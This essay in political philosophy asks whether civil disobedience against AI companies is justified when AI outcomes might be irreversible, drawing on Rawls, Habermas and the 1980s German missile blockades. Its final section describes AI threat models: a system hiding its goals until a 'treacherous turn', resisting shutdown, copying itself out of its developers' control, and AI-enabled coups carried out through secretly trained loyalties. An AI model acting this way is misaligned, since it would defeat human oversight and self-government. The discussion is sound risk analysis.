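# Irreversible AI outcomes and civil disobedience in defence of future democratic choice

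## The democratic objection to breaking the law, and the reply from irreversibility

Civil disobedience is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law meant to change a law or policy. People in democracies have used it against racial segregation, nuclear missiles and oil drilling, and since 2024 a small group called Stop AI has used it against companies in San Francisco that build advanced artificial intelligence. Critics object that citizens in a democracy who lose an argument can keep arguing and may win the next vote, so they should obey the law in the meantime. One reply is that this objection holds only if the next vote can still put things right. If AI could kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say in their own government, the next vote might come too late.

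The fear behind the reply involves superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Those who worry about recursive self-improvement think it could take AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence before governments had time to react.

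### Rawls on when to break the law

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* (2007) calls the American philosopher John Rawls's account the most widely accepted. Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law, usually done to change the law or government policy. Protesters need not break the very law they object to. This matters for AI because no statute orders anyone to build it, so protesters have no such law to disobey. They may trespass or block traffic instead. On Rawls's account, they must act openly and accept the legal consequences, because accepting punishment helps convince others that they are sincere. He sees civil disobedience as a kind of speech addressed to the majority's sense of justice. It can warn, he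 writes, but "it is not itself a threat". The militant, by contrast, thinks the system too unjust to appeal to, and may therefore dodge punishment or try to force a change.

Rawls sets three conditions for civil disobedience in a nearly just society, which has a working democratic constitution but still some serious injustices. The protest should answer a substantial and clear injustice, by which he mostly means a violation of basic liberties or of fair equality of opportunity. The protesters should have tried lawful means in good faith and failed, though they need not have exhausted them, since another petition is always possible. And they should hold back if so many groups with equally good cases would be breaking the law at once that respect for the constitution would suffer. He treats these conditions as presumptions. For example, if a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority,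 he would not expect the believers to try lawful appeals first.

AI protest does not fit easily with Rawls's demand for a clear injustice. He wants wrongs that anyone can see, like denying a minority the vote. He advises against disobedience over most economic policy, because judging it takes "theoretical and speculative beliefs" and a lot of statistics, and reasonable people will disagree. A forecast of AI catastrophe looks much more like the economic case. But Rawls also gives preference to protest against injustices that obstruct the removal of others, and an outcome that ended self-government would obstruct the removal of them all. A defender can therefore say that AI protest concerns the right kind of wrong, but has to admit that the wrong is far less visible than Rawls would like.

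### Why the losers of a vote should obey and wait

All this presupposes that citizens normally ought to obey laws they voted against, but it is not obvious why they should. The reason cannot be that majorities are right. As Peter Singer points out in *Practical Ethics*, if 49 per cent of the population can be wrong, so can 51 per cent.

Singer (1973) had taken up the problem earlier, in *Democracy and disobedience*. He starts from small, simple societies, works out a theory of political obligation for an ideal democracy, and then asks how closely real governments approach the ideal. In *Practical Ethics* he argues from fair compromise. People have competing claims to power and need a peaceful way to settle disputes. A procedure that gives nobody more ultimate power than anyone else is a compromise that everyone can accept, while any other procedure favours some people and invites resistance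 from the rest. Someone who accepts the result only when he wins is, in effect, asking for more than an equal share of power.

Thomas Christiano, a later defender of democratic authority, relies on equality more directly. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he argues that because people disagree about what justice requires, they need a way of making decisions in which each can see that the others treat him as an equal. Giving everyone an equal say meets that need, and a citizen who ignores the outcome puts his own judgment above everyone else's. *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), an excerpt from Jason Brennan's book *Against Democracy*, quotes Christiano's harshest version of the charge, that the disobedient citizen treats himself "like a god or the others like children". This seems overstated, since one can think one's neighbours wrong about a particular law without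 thinking them children. But the underlying view is demanding. Ten explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that, on this view, citizens have a duty to obey even when the majority is mistaken about what equality requires, provided that the mistake does not violate public equality itself.

This is bearable even when the mistake is serious, in large part because democracies can correct themselves. Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), thought political theory should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. He took the mark of a democracy to be that its people can remove their rulers without bloodshed. Juan Linz, a political scientist who studied how democracies collapse, described democracy as government *pro tempore*, in which the winners hold power for a limited time and then the losers get another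 chance. Adam Przeworski, in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), used the same feature to explain why defeated parties comply. A party will accept defeat when the prospect of winning later, discounted for the delay, makes complying worth more than trying to overturn the result.

Przeworski explains what losers do, but showing what they ought to do requires a further moral premise. Roughly, the premise is that it is fair to ask people to obey if their defeat is temporary and they keep the means to reverse it. Together with the arguments from fair compromise and equal say, this supports a duty to wait, under which those who lose a democratic decision should obey it while they seek its reversal by lawful means. Rawls has something like this in mind when he allows disobedience only after "a decent period of time" for ordinary political appeals.

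Christiano's own theory contains a hint that the duty depends partly on the chance of reversal, though how much is a harder question. The entry on democracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his treatment of persistent minorities, groups that lose every vote because the rest of the electorate always votes together against them. Members of such a group have as many votes per head as everybody else, but on Christiano's view the democracy has less authority over them because their fundamental interests are visibly and repeatedly set back. His reason concerns equality, not correction as such, but the case does suggest that a formally equal vote is not enough if losing is permanent. Velasco (2016), in *Revitalizing democracy through civil disobedience*, goes further when explaining the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that the minority consents only on condition that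 the majority decides after open debate and that the decision "can be revised".

### The reply, step by step

The reply to the democratic objection can then be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The duty to wait rests partly on the chance that a democracy can correct its mistakes later.
2. Some possible outcomes of AI development would remove that chance.
3. Lawful means may not act before such an outcome arrives or becomes unavoidable.
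4. Civil disobedience can help to keep the choice open.

Conclusion: where these premises hold, the duty to wait is weaker than it is in ordinary democratic disputes.

Premise 2 requires foreclosing outcomes, meaning irreversible outcomes that also take away people's ability to decide later. A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take so much time or so many resources that it would no longer help the people affected. Many ordinary decisions are irreversible in this sense. Singer, in the chapter *Ends and Means*, discusses the blockade of an access road to the site of the proposed Franklin river dam in Australia, and mentions the irreplaceable wilderness that a dam destroys. But citizens who lose a wild river can still vote on the next dam, and can vote out the government that approved the last one. Human extinction would be a foreclosing outcome, and so would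 permanent loss of political control, whether to machines or to a few people who command them.

All four premises are open to reasonable dispute, and each needs a different kind of support. Premise 1 is a claim in democratic theory, that majority rule binds people only while they can revise its results. If having an equal say is enough to support the duty to obey the law, irreversibility makes no difference and the argument fails. Premise 2 is a claim about AI, and each feared outcome has to be examined separately, since extinction and entrenched rule would come about in different ways and the evidence for them differs. Premise 3 requires comparing the pace of AI development with the pace of legislation, including whether lawmakers can know enough to act while acting is still easy. Premise 4 raises the moral question of whether protesters are handing the decision back to the public or trying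 to make it for them, and the factual question of whether that kind of protest has any effect.

Even if all four premises hold, a particular protest may still be wrong. Stopping AI has its own risks, and a delay could lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented. Someone who wants to act on the argument has to compare the danger of waiting with the danger of stopping, and the premises don't establish which is greater.

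### Why the duty is weaker and not void

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which democratic authority can fail. Sometimes the reasons for obeying still apply, but stronger reasons outweigh them. For example, when a country votes for an unjust war, citizens owe each other respect for the vote, but they may owe more to the people their country is about to attack. In other cases the reasons for obeying disappear, or nearly disappear, because the decision destroys what gave it authority.

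Christiano thinks that violations of core democratic or liberal rights work in the second way. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider had objected that even a bad democratic decision must always carry some weight. Christiano answers with the case of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If the decision had real weight, it is hard to see how one person's vote could outweigh it. Yet the decision clearly deserves no respect, so he concludes that it had no weight to begin with.

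Christiano is talking about an assembly that *knowingly* violates rights, in a way that is clear to the public. A defender of AI protest therefore can't use his point to show that the duty to obey vanishes altogether, even if a policy that ends everyone's vote is worse than one that suspends a single person's. A legislature that declines to halt AI research has not voted to abolish elections. It has judged, perhaps very badly, that the danger is small or worth running. People disagree about that, and an equal say is meant for disagreements of this sort. Losing the chance to correct the decision removes one reason for the duty to wait, but the duty to respect everyone's equal say remains. The duty to wait is therefore weakened, to a degree that depends on how likely the foreclosing outcome is and how soon it might come.

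The stronger conclusion also has a practical problem. If a frightening enough forecast cancelled the duty to obey, anyone with such a forecast would be free to break the law, including someone who believed that every year of delay in AI meant millions of patients would die. *Ends and Means* describes how activists against abortion and activists against animal experiments have both compared what they oppose to the crimes of the Nazis, and both believed their own lawbreaking was well justified. Singer does not think any authority can settle such claims for citizens. They have to decide for themselves, and so they can be wrong. The remaining part of the duty to wait limits the damage when they are wrong, because it still requires them to act openly, avoid violence, accept the punishment and leave the final decision to others.

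People who are not yet born have no vote. Singer used this point to defend climate protesters in his Project Syndicate article *In Defense of the Art-Targeting Climate Activists*, arguing that democracies show too little concern for future generations. Their lack of a vote is a separate issue from self-correction, and it adds to the case against waiting. But it does not give today's protesters a mandate, because future people cannot appoint them.

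### What the activists themselves argue

Opponents of AI development disagree about lawbreaking. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI's two founders were both previously involved in Pause AI, another protest group, whose organiser Holly Elmore expelled them after they pushed for illegal tactics. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes Stop AI as explicitly in favour of civil disobedience.

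Stop AI makes much of the argument from irreversibility in an undated proposal. The group warns of extinction and adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than any one human across all domains, has the power to "permanently destroy democracy". It places the "point of no return" at the moment when AI can invent new AI better than the best human expert can, which is premise 2. It also complains that companies produce new systems far faster than officials can understand them, which is close to premise 3. It argues, as the reply requires, that little is lost if the group is wrong and AGI takes longer than it expects, but that there will be no second chance if AGI comes within a year or two. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a 2024 post by one of the group's organisers, provides material for premise 4 by explaining a planned blockade partly as a signal to worried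 members of the public that they can act too.

Premise 1 is missing from both texts, since neither discusses a duty to obey the law after losing a vote. The activists mostly claim that they have not lost. The proposal cites a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans said regulators should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, and another Stop AI text says that the group "exercises the will of the people". This is a different defence, and Singer thinks it is easier to make, because disobedience can restore the democratic process when representatives ignore what most people want. Still, a poll is not a vote, and the organiser who wrote the 2024 post conceded that clicking on a poll answer takes little commitment and that most Americans probably did not feel strongly about the matter yet.

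The proposal also calls the United States government "tyrannical" for failing to protect people from AI. Taken literally, the word would put the group outside Rawls's theory, which covers only citizens who accept their constitution as legitimate. But in the same document the group promises never to turn violent and says it would prefer amicable relations with governments, so "tyrannical" is perhaps best read as rhetoric.

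The full argument is therefore a reconstruction. Its claims about AI and the need to act soon come from the activists, and its account of why people should normally wait comes from political philosophers, most of whom were writing about other subjects. The activists would need the full argument only if they were wrong that most people support them, either because the public was undecided or because it had considered the danger and sided with the companies.

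## Does majority rule depend on decisions being reversible?

West Germans publicly debated this question in the early 1980s, when NATO planned to station new American nuclear missiles in their country. The governing parties backed the plan and had won an election in March 1983. Opponents answered that an election could not settle the matter in the ordinary way, because no later parliament could undo a nuclear war. Some of them staged sit-ins in front of the bases. Defending them required something like the first premise of the argument from irreversibility, that the duty to wait rests partly on a democracy's power to correct its mistakes. Philosophers and lawyers directly debated whether that premise is true.

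### The missiles, the reactors and the blockades

NATO presented the missiles as a reply to the Soviet Union's new SS-20s. *Habermas e a desobediência civil* (Feldhaus, 2023) draws on Peter Quint's history of the protests to describe the peace movement's objections. The protesters thought the missiles made nuclear war on German soil more likely and so violated the constitutional right to life. They also thought West Germany was handing part of its sovereignty to the American president, who alone would decide whether to fire the missiles.

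The blockades began in July 1981, when thirteen people blocked the entrance to a German army base at Großengstingen, near Stuttgart. The base had housed older American nuclear missiles since 1976. A year later about 700 people blockaded it for a week. They worked in six-hour shifts, in some fifty groups of about fifteen, and had trained not to react to provocation. Police arrested around 400 of them. Quint concludes that the action had little effect on the missiles, but it was the first large-scale civil disobedience against nuclear missiles in Germany, and it shaped the later protests at Mutlangen, one of the towns that received the new Pershing II missiles. Those protests lasted from 1983 to 1987 and included an almost unbroken four-week blockade in the autumn of 1986. They ended after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty that removed the missiles.

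Opponents of nuclear power had already used similar methods in the 1970s, for instance by occupying the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl. Their argument about irreversibility was simpler in one way, because it did not depend on anything going wrong. Andrae's *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (2017) treats nuclear waste as the classic example of a strictly irreversible consequence. A country that regrets its reactors can shut them down and switch to renewable energy, but somebody will still have to look after the waste for ten thousand years, long after the people who had the cheaper electricity have died.

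Andrae uses the example to distinguish revisable decisions from reversible consequences. A decision is revisable if a later majority can repeal it, and its consequences are reversible if people can get back the choices they had before. A law on nuclear power is easy to repeal, but the waste remains, so a decision can be revisable while its consequences are permanent. He quotes Przeworski's remark that "the essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively", and points out that it means something only if decisions are revisable and their consequences are reversible.

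### What Habermas argued

Jürgen Habermas addressed the dispute twice, in a talk to a Social Democratic forum in September 1983, shortly before the largest demonstrations, and in an article for the January 1984 issue of the magazine *Merkur*. He reprinted both as *Herbst 83* (1985). The talk is known in English as "Civil Disobedience: Litmus Test for the Democratic Constitutional State". He was arguing against government politicians who insisted that non-violent resistance was itself violence, and against the many German lawyers who thought that civil disobedience was simply illegal and that there was nothing more to discuss.

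Habermas adopts Rawls's definition of civil disobedience and starts from the premise that a constitutional state expects its citizens to obey willingly, because they see that its laws deserve obedience, and not merely from fear of punishment. Correct procedure alone cannot secure this, because a citizen who is told that parliament debated and passed a law can still ask why he should accept what parliament passes. The answer has to come from principles that everyone affected could accept after reflection, such as basic rights and popular sovereignty. Citizens can judge the state's laws against these principles and sometimes find them wanting, so the state can claim only qualified obedience.

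Habermas argues that a state that gives bills three readings in parliament and lets litigants appeal to higher courts evidently expects to revise many of its decisions, and that nobody has shown these official chances are enough. His opponents took the same arrangements as proof that citizens need no others. The people who feel an injustice first usually have little access to parliament or the press, so disobedience may be their last means of getting an error corrected. Habermas allows them only to appeal to the majority, however, and he warns that they may be mistaken and that history will not always vindicate them.

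So far this would cover protest against almost any bad law, reversible or not. Habermas needs irreversibility because, as he concedes, stationing the missiles was not an obvious violation of basic rights like the violations Martin Luther King fought. In the *Merkur* article he calls the right to life a weak candidate for the violated right, since supporters of the missiles could invoke it equally well. If he cannot show that the decision clearly wronged anyone, he has to find fault with how the country reached it.

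Habermas relies for his facts on Erhard Eppler, a Social Democratic politician. Eppler believed that the United States had given up deterrence through mutual vulnerability and now wanted to be able to win a limited nuclear war so that it could threaten one. The Pershing II could destroy the Soviet command within minutes, so the Soviet Union would have to put the German launch sites at the top of its target list. Habermas thinks this reading is supported well enough to take seriously, though he does not claim that Eppler is right on every point. He asks whether, if it is correct, a bare majority in the Bundestag was enough to decide something that affected the survival of whole peoples.

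Helmut Simon, a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, had asked much the same question at a church congress in Hanover, namely whether a simple majority is always sufficient, even for decisions that both cannot easily be undone by a new majority and may be deadly for everyone if they are wrong. He concluded that the use of weapons of mass destruction, like slavery, should never be put to a vote.

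Habermas turns Simon's question into a rule. Majority decisions keep their power to legitimise only under certain minimal conditions, including that there are no born minorities, which resemble the persistent minorities in Christiano's theory, and that the majority does not take irreversible decisions. His brief explanation is that people vote because they lack the time and information to argue until they agree, and the value of the vote depends on how close its results come to what a full discussion or a fair compromise would have produced. He doesn't spell out the link to irreversibility, but it seems to be that a vote can stand in for agreement while discussion continues and may still correct the result, whereas an irreversible decision makes a hurried guess final.

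In the milder *Merkur* article, Habermas calls irreversible majority decisions "unreasonable" because they could be wrong. To the objection that missiles can be removed, he replies that they can, although experience made it seem unlikely, but that the irreversibility lies in the military doctrine behind them. If the new doctrine lasted as long as the old one, there would be ample time for a technical fault or human error to start a war. The government denied that any such doctrine existed. Habermas replied that, even with respectable arguments on both sides, nobody was entitled to risk violating the conditions of majority rule.

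Saying that a decision would be unreasonable is different from saying that a majority *may not* make it. Reinhold Zippelius (1987), a German constitutional lawyer writing in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* with these protests in mind, insists on separating the majority's right to decide from the prudence of holding back. An imprudent decision can still be binding. Habermas's article may therefore establish less than his talk claimed, and even in the talk he said only that he *suspected* the justification for the blockades lay here.

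Habermas looked to Claus Offe for a remedy. Offe, a sociologist, had studied the conditions under which majority rule works and deserves acceptance, and he edited the 1984 collection *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy") with the political scientist Bernd Guggenberger. As Habermas reports him, Offe proposed that citizens apply majority rule to itself, so that a majority would also decide which matters majorities may settle, by what procedure and within what limits. This is much weaker than the ban on irreversible decisions in the 1983 talk. That ban is Habermas's own, and he credits the point about irreversibility to Simon. Offe's proposal also has a difficulty, since the majority that wanted the missiles would presumably have voted to let a majority decide on them.

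### Was the decision irreversible at all?

Feldhaus finds it unclear why Habermas considered the missile deployment irreversible. A war would have been irreversible, but nobody had voted for one. Until a war broke out, a later government could have withdrawn the missiles, and a treaty did remove them within a few years.

This is a serious problem for the rule as Habermas worded it, and it applies to AI as well. A legislature that allows a company to train a dangerous model can withdraw its permission the following week, but it cannot undo a catastrophe that happens in between. A rule that covered only irreversible decisions would miss both cases, so a defender has to extend it to decisions that create a risk of an irreversible outcome. But nearly everything a government does creates some such risk. A parliament that approves a motorway knows that people will die on it. The extended rule therefore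 needs a threshold for how likely and how bad the outcome must be, which Habermas does not supply.

The motorway example also shows that irreversible losses are common. Andrae gives deaths in war as the extreme case. He also cites economists who gave Margaret Thatcher's reforms and the settlement policy of Israel's Likud governments as examples of governments narrowing their successors' choices. If majorities were forbidden to cause any irreversible loss, they could hardly govern.

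The best reply relies on the second half of Simon's question, which asks about decisions that may be deadly for everyone. After a lost war, a privatisation that went badly or the damming of a wild river, the surviving citizens can still vote on what comes next. The loss to a soldier who died in the war is final, but the argument from self-correction is about what a people can still do together. It therefore applies with full force only to foreclosing outcomes, which take away that shared ability to choose. A large nuclear war might be one, but nuclear waste is not, even though it lasts ten thousand years.

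### Refusing can be irreversible too

Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, gave a paper on the missile protests at a Social Democratic conference in Bonn in 1983. He pointed out that rejecting the missiles would have had no broader support than accepting them. As Feldhaus reports the argument, accepting them therefore broke no principle of legitimacy that refusing them would not also have broken. Dworkin also thought it far from clear whether the missiles would provoke or deter aggression. If they deterred it, refusing them might have led to the war that the protesters feared.

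William Smith, who is broadly sympathetic to Habermas, makes the related criticism in *Civil Disobedience and Social Power* (2008) that demanding something close to ideal agreement sets too high a standard for legitimacy. He argues that the country has to decide a momentous question one way or the other, and that a majority vote may be the only fair and workable way to do so, provided that basic rights are secure and the debate is not too distorted.

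One can answer Dworkin that options with equal numbers of votes can have unequal consequences. A parliament that rejected the missiles in 1983 could have accepted them in 1984, but if it had accepted them and a nuclear war had followed, it could not have gone back. In general, if only one of two options leaves the other open, there is a reason to ask more of a majority that wants the option that doesn't.

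This is a good answer, but only where one option really is harder to reverse than the other. The government feared that something irreversible might happen if the country went without missiles. Nobody could know which option left more open without settling the strategic dispute itself. When Habermas said that balanced arguments did not justify the risk, he counted only the risk of deploying the missiles. If both options might have ended in nuclear war, the losers of either vote had the same complaint about irreversibility, and supporters of the missiles would have been equally entitled to block roads after a refusal.

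Habermas did not always apply this test himself. Critics pointed out that the previous Social Democratic and Liberal government's treaties with the Eastern bloc had also rested on narrow majorities. In a footnote to *Herbst 83*, he dismisses the comparison by asking whether one could place those treaties in the same moral and historical perspective as civil rights or the outlawing of weapons of mass destruction. But whether a treaty serves a great moral cause has no bearing on whether later voters can withdraw from it. A better reply would have been that a later government could have renounced the treaties, with some damage to diplomatic relations, and that the voters would still have been alive to elect that government.

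### A veto for the minority

If the majority may not decide a question, something will still happen, and usually it will be what the minority wanted. Zippelius cites the Polish parliament's *liberum veto*, which let a single deputy block a decision, as a warning of what happens to a state that requires everyone's consent. Like Singer and Christiano, he bases majority rule on everyone's equal standing, not on the majority's wisdom. He admits that the outvoted lose some of their freedom, and thinks that basic rights should limit this loss. But he thinks that giving each citizen a right to opt out of majority rule whenever the stakes seemed high enough would endanger the whole order.

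This is a strong objection to a ban on irreversible majority decisions, but a much weaker one to a sit-in. A protester who breaks the law openly and accepts arrest has not vetoed anything. At Großengstingen the police took away some 400 people, and the missiles stayed. Habermas says explicitly that lawbreakers may take on the role of the sovereign only to appeal to the majority, which remains free to refuse again.

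Dworkin thought that the blockaders, rather than appealing to anyone, meant to make the policy so burdensome that the majority would give it up unconvinced. He called this civil blackmail, and concluded that disobedience over the missiles was very hard to justify whatever one thought of nuclear deterrence. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply in the journal *Radical Philosophy* that borrowed the title of Dworkin's own paper, treated this as a challenge to be met. Whether a given blockade is an appeal or an attempt at coercion depends on how people carry it out, not on whether the decision they oppose can be reversed. A minority isn't entitled to make a decision just because the majority's decision would be final.

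### Supermajorities, courts and delay

Someone could accept all of Habermas's worries about irreversible decisions and still think he drew the wrong conclusion. If such decisions need special care, the constitution should provide it, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote, a second vote after an election, or review by a court. The German constitution already does something similar. Amending it takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and a few of its principles cannot be amended at all. Simon's questions in Hanover were partly about such safeguards, since he asked how the country could accept the missiles without a formal law passed after public debate.

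This is surely good advice for people who write constitutions, but it does not tell citizens what they owe to a decision that a bare majority has already taken without such safeguards. Habermas doubted that lawful channels could achieve much in 1983. Parliament had agreed to a two-day debate only under pressure from the street, and as far as he knew the governing Christian Democrats had not released their members from the party line for the vote on 22 November. He also asked whether Germans were seriously meant to go to court like the British women who had sued President Reagan in New York. His complaints about a rushed parliament are fair, but they fall well short of showing that lawful means had run out. The peace movement had just organised the largest demonstrations in the history of the Federal Republic and could expect another election within four years.

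The objection does affect what protesters should ask for. If their complaint is that the country is about to make a permanent choice too lightly, the fitting demand is a delay, a proper vote or a higher threshold. It would be inconsistent for them to object to a bare majority's power to settle the matter permanently and then demand that the government settle it permanently in their favour.

A supermajority requirement protects whatever happens when nobody can assemble the votes. For the missiles, that would have been the cautious option, no deployment. But companies build AI without asking parliament first, so requiring two thirds of a legislature to restrain them would protect AI development. The requirement would work as a safeguard only where developers already needed public permission to go ahead.

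### The people who cannot vote yet

The losers discussed so far took part in the vote. Andrae points out that the constitution derives all state authority from the people, while those who vote at any one time are a small part of the people over time. "One person, one vote" gives no vote to those born later, who inherit the results. He imagines a vote that includes every living and future generation, and uses it to ask whether those now living may leave their successors fewer options than they had themselves. Goodwill may not protect those successors. Andrae quotes Offe's observation that we can hope to meet our great-grandchildren at most, and need not fear the reproaches of the generations after them.

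The American political theorist Dennis Thompson developed a theory to address this gap in *Representing Future Generations* (2010). Democracies favour the present, partly for the good reason that governments ought to answer to the people who elect them. No one can properly represent the wishes of people who do not exist yet, because nobody knows what they will want. Thompson therefore proposes democratic trusteeship, in which the living act as trustees of the democratic process and leave later citizens at least as much capacity to govern themselves as they have themselves. Trustees have to make sure that people in 2100 can choose between forests and factories, for example, but they need not guess which those people will prefer.

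Trusteeship supports the narrow reading of irreversibility over the broad one. A generation that leaves its successors poorer may have treated them badly, but it has failed as a trustee only if it leaves them less able to rule themselves. The theory also does not make protesters the trustees, since Thompson looks to institutions to fill that role.

The German Constitutional Court gave a similar idea legal force in its climate order of March 2021. Germany's 2019 climate law required greenhouse gas emissions to fall 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, but left later cuts largely undecided. Young people and others complained that this pushed the burden onto their later lives. The court agreed in part. Countries can emit only so much more carbon dioxide if warming is to stay within the agreed limits, and the law allowed Germany to use up most of its share by 2030. Since almost everything people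 do still causes emissions, later cuts might have to be abrupt enough to restrict nearly every kind of freedom. The court held that basic rights protect freedom over time, and that one generation may not use a large share of the remaining carbon budget and leave the next to make drastic cuts.

The order is a striking precedent, because the judges found that a future loss of choice already wronged people living now. But it gives only limited support to the German blockaders, or to anyone blocking an AI company's door. The court upheld the rights of living people, did not grant individual rights to the unborn, and let the 2030 target stand. It left climate policy to the parliamentary majority, but required the majority to plan further ahead and spread the burden more fairly, and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to do so. Parliament changed the law within months, raising the 2030 target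 to 65 per cent and bringing climate neutrality forward to 2045. The change came through lawful means, in a country whose constitution expressly mentions responsibility for future generations.

Douda (2024) goes much further in *Wenn Recht zu Unrecht wird, wird Widerstand zur Pflicht?*, a master's thesis from Vienna, arguing that citizens have a *duty* to act when the state's failure leads to irreversible threats to democratic society or the common good. Douda focuses mainly on climate change and imagines citizens who act on scientifically established findings after exhausting every lawful means. The conclusion is at least arguable if both conditions are met, but forecasts of what AI will do are not established in that way.

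### Does the majority lose its authority, or some of it?

The strong thesis is that a majority has no authority to take an irreversible decision, so the losers have no obligation to obey it. The weak thesis is that the decision keeps its authority but gives people less reason to obey than a correctable one would. Simon's list of matters that cannot be put to a vote fits the strong thesis, as does Habermas's flat prohibition. Habermas's later word, "unreasonable", is compatible with the weak thesis. So is Andrae's thesis that majority decisions have a higher democratic quality when their consequences are reversible, since irreversible decisions could still have some democratic quality.

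The strong thesis seems credible only in the sort of case Christiano had in mind, where a majority knowingly destroys the equal say that gave it authority. In other cases it fails, because somebody has to judge which decisions are irreversible. Smith, following the political theorist Lasse Thomassen, observes that people disagree deeply about this and that civil disobedience is often an attempt to change a society's mind about it. If the majority is the judge, as Offe proposed, the limit will seldom restrain it, while letting the protesters judge gives them a veto after all. The strong thesis would also forbid a country to choose either of two options when both might close off future choices.

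The weak thesis avoids these troubles because it removes no decision from the majority's control. It also has some support from Zippelius, who is on the other side of the debate. He attributes whatever reasonableness majority rule has to a process of trial and error whose decisions people can revise, and to the chance that today's minority will be tomorrow's majority. If these are among the reasons for accepting defeat, a minority has less reason to accept it when they are absent.

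A critic can reply, with Christiano, that the real reason to accept majority decisions was always equality, and that a vote on an irreversible matter treats people as equals as well as any other vote does. This is the most important objection to the first premise, and it is partly correct. But someone who cares about equal say has reason to worry about a decision by living voters that may leave nobody with a say, including later generations, who would never get to vote on anything. The critic may prefer to say that the duty to obey keeps its full strength but the interests of later citizens sometimes outweigh it. The choice between these descriptions makes little difference to a protester deciding whether to sit down in a road.

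The first premise therefore holds in its weak form, but how much it weakens the duty to obey depends partly on whether the alternative is comparably dangerous. The missiles of 1983 carried a real risk of accidental war, but the government had a serious argument that refusing them was dangerous too, and a later government could send them back. In this case, the premise weakens the duty somewhat, but probably not by very much. Habermas described himself as a sympathiser who inclined towards thinking the blockades justified, and he said in both essays that he was not calling on anyone to join them.

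## Which AI outcomes would take away later choice?

The irreversibility of a feared outcome weakens the duty to wait only if that outcome would leave people unable to decide again. Opponents of AI development fear harms ranging from lost jobs and noisy data centres to dictatorship and extinction, and voters would still be free to respond to several of these. Anyone judging a protest therefore needs to know which kind of harm the protesters fear.

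Most cases can be classified by asking two questions. Could the people affected get back roughly what they had, soon and easily enough for it to be worthwhile? If not, could they and their successors still choose what happens next and enforce that choice?

| Class of harm | Can people undo it? | Can they still decide what comes next? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly but correctable | Yes, at a price | Yes | A bad tariff that the next parliament repeals |
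| Irreversible, with democracy intact | No | Yes | Nuclear waste |
| Foreclosing | No | No | Human extinction |

A country can hold regular elections and still belong in the bottom row if the winners control nothing. Foreclosure also comes in degrees. A dictatorship that lasts sixty years takes away the political choices of nearly everyone who was an adult when it began, even if their grandchildren overthrow it. For a protester told to wait for the next election, sixty years is about as bad as for ever. But claiming that the loss would be permanent requires much more evidence than claiming it would last for decades.

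### Losing control to AI

The most familiar fear is that people will build a very capable AI system whose goals differ from theirs and be unable to stop it. Developers shape a system's behaviour by training it, but they cannot yet reliably tell what goals the training has produced. A system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not pursue that goal once switched off. It would also have a reason to hide its intention to resist while people could still defeat it. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, summarise the version in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a system behaves as its developers wish until it is powerful enough to take a "treacherous turn". By then it might have copied itself to computers outside their control and acquired enough money or weapons to resist them.

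People might die out because of AI, or survive without any power over it. Either outcome would take away later choice. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that if humans disappeared but most other mammals did not, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. This may matter for the value of the distant future, but it would not restore people's ability to choose.

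Loss of control is therefore easy to classify, and the dispute is over whether it would happen. The argument that it would relies mostly on what a capable system would have reason to do, since nobody has seen a system take over a country. It also matters whether smaller failures would come first, because a democracy that survives one can act on what it learned. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that there may be no useful warning, because the most dangerous systems might seem well behaved until it is too late.

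### Seizing power with AI's help

Humans could also be in charge of an outcome that takes away later choice. So far, anyone who wanted to seize a government has needed many other people, because soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep offices running. The Shah of Iran had oil money and a large army, but his regime fell in 1979 after oil workers went on strike and the army declared itself neutral.

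*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a would-be ruler's dependence on other people's cooperation, so that fewer people would have a chance to refuse. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into systems that the army or the civil service later adopted. Or a small group could keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might oppose it.

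An AI-assisted coup might not take away later choice for long. Many dictators have lost power, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years. To show that an AI-assisted coup would be different, a defender of the argument has to explain why the usual ways of removing dictators would stop working.

### How rulers or values could become permanent

The fullest attempt at such an explanation is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first released in 2022. They list four things that have destabilised governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion from within. They then ask whether AGI, which they define as AI that matches any particular person at every task and at no greater cost, could remove these sources of instability.

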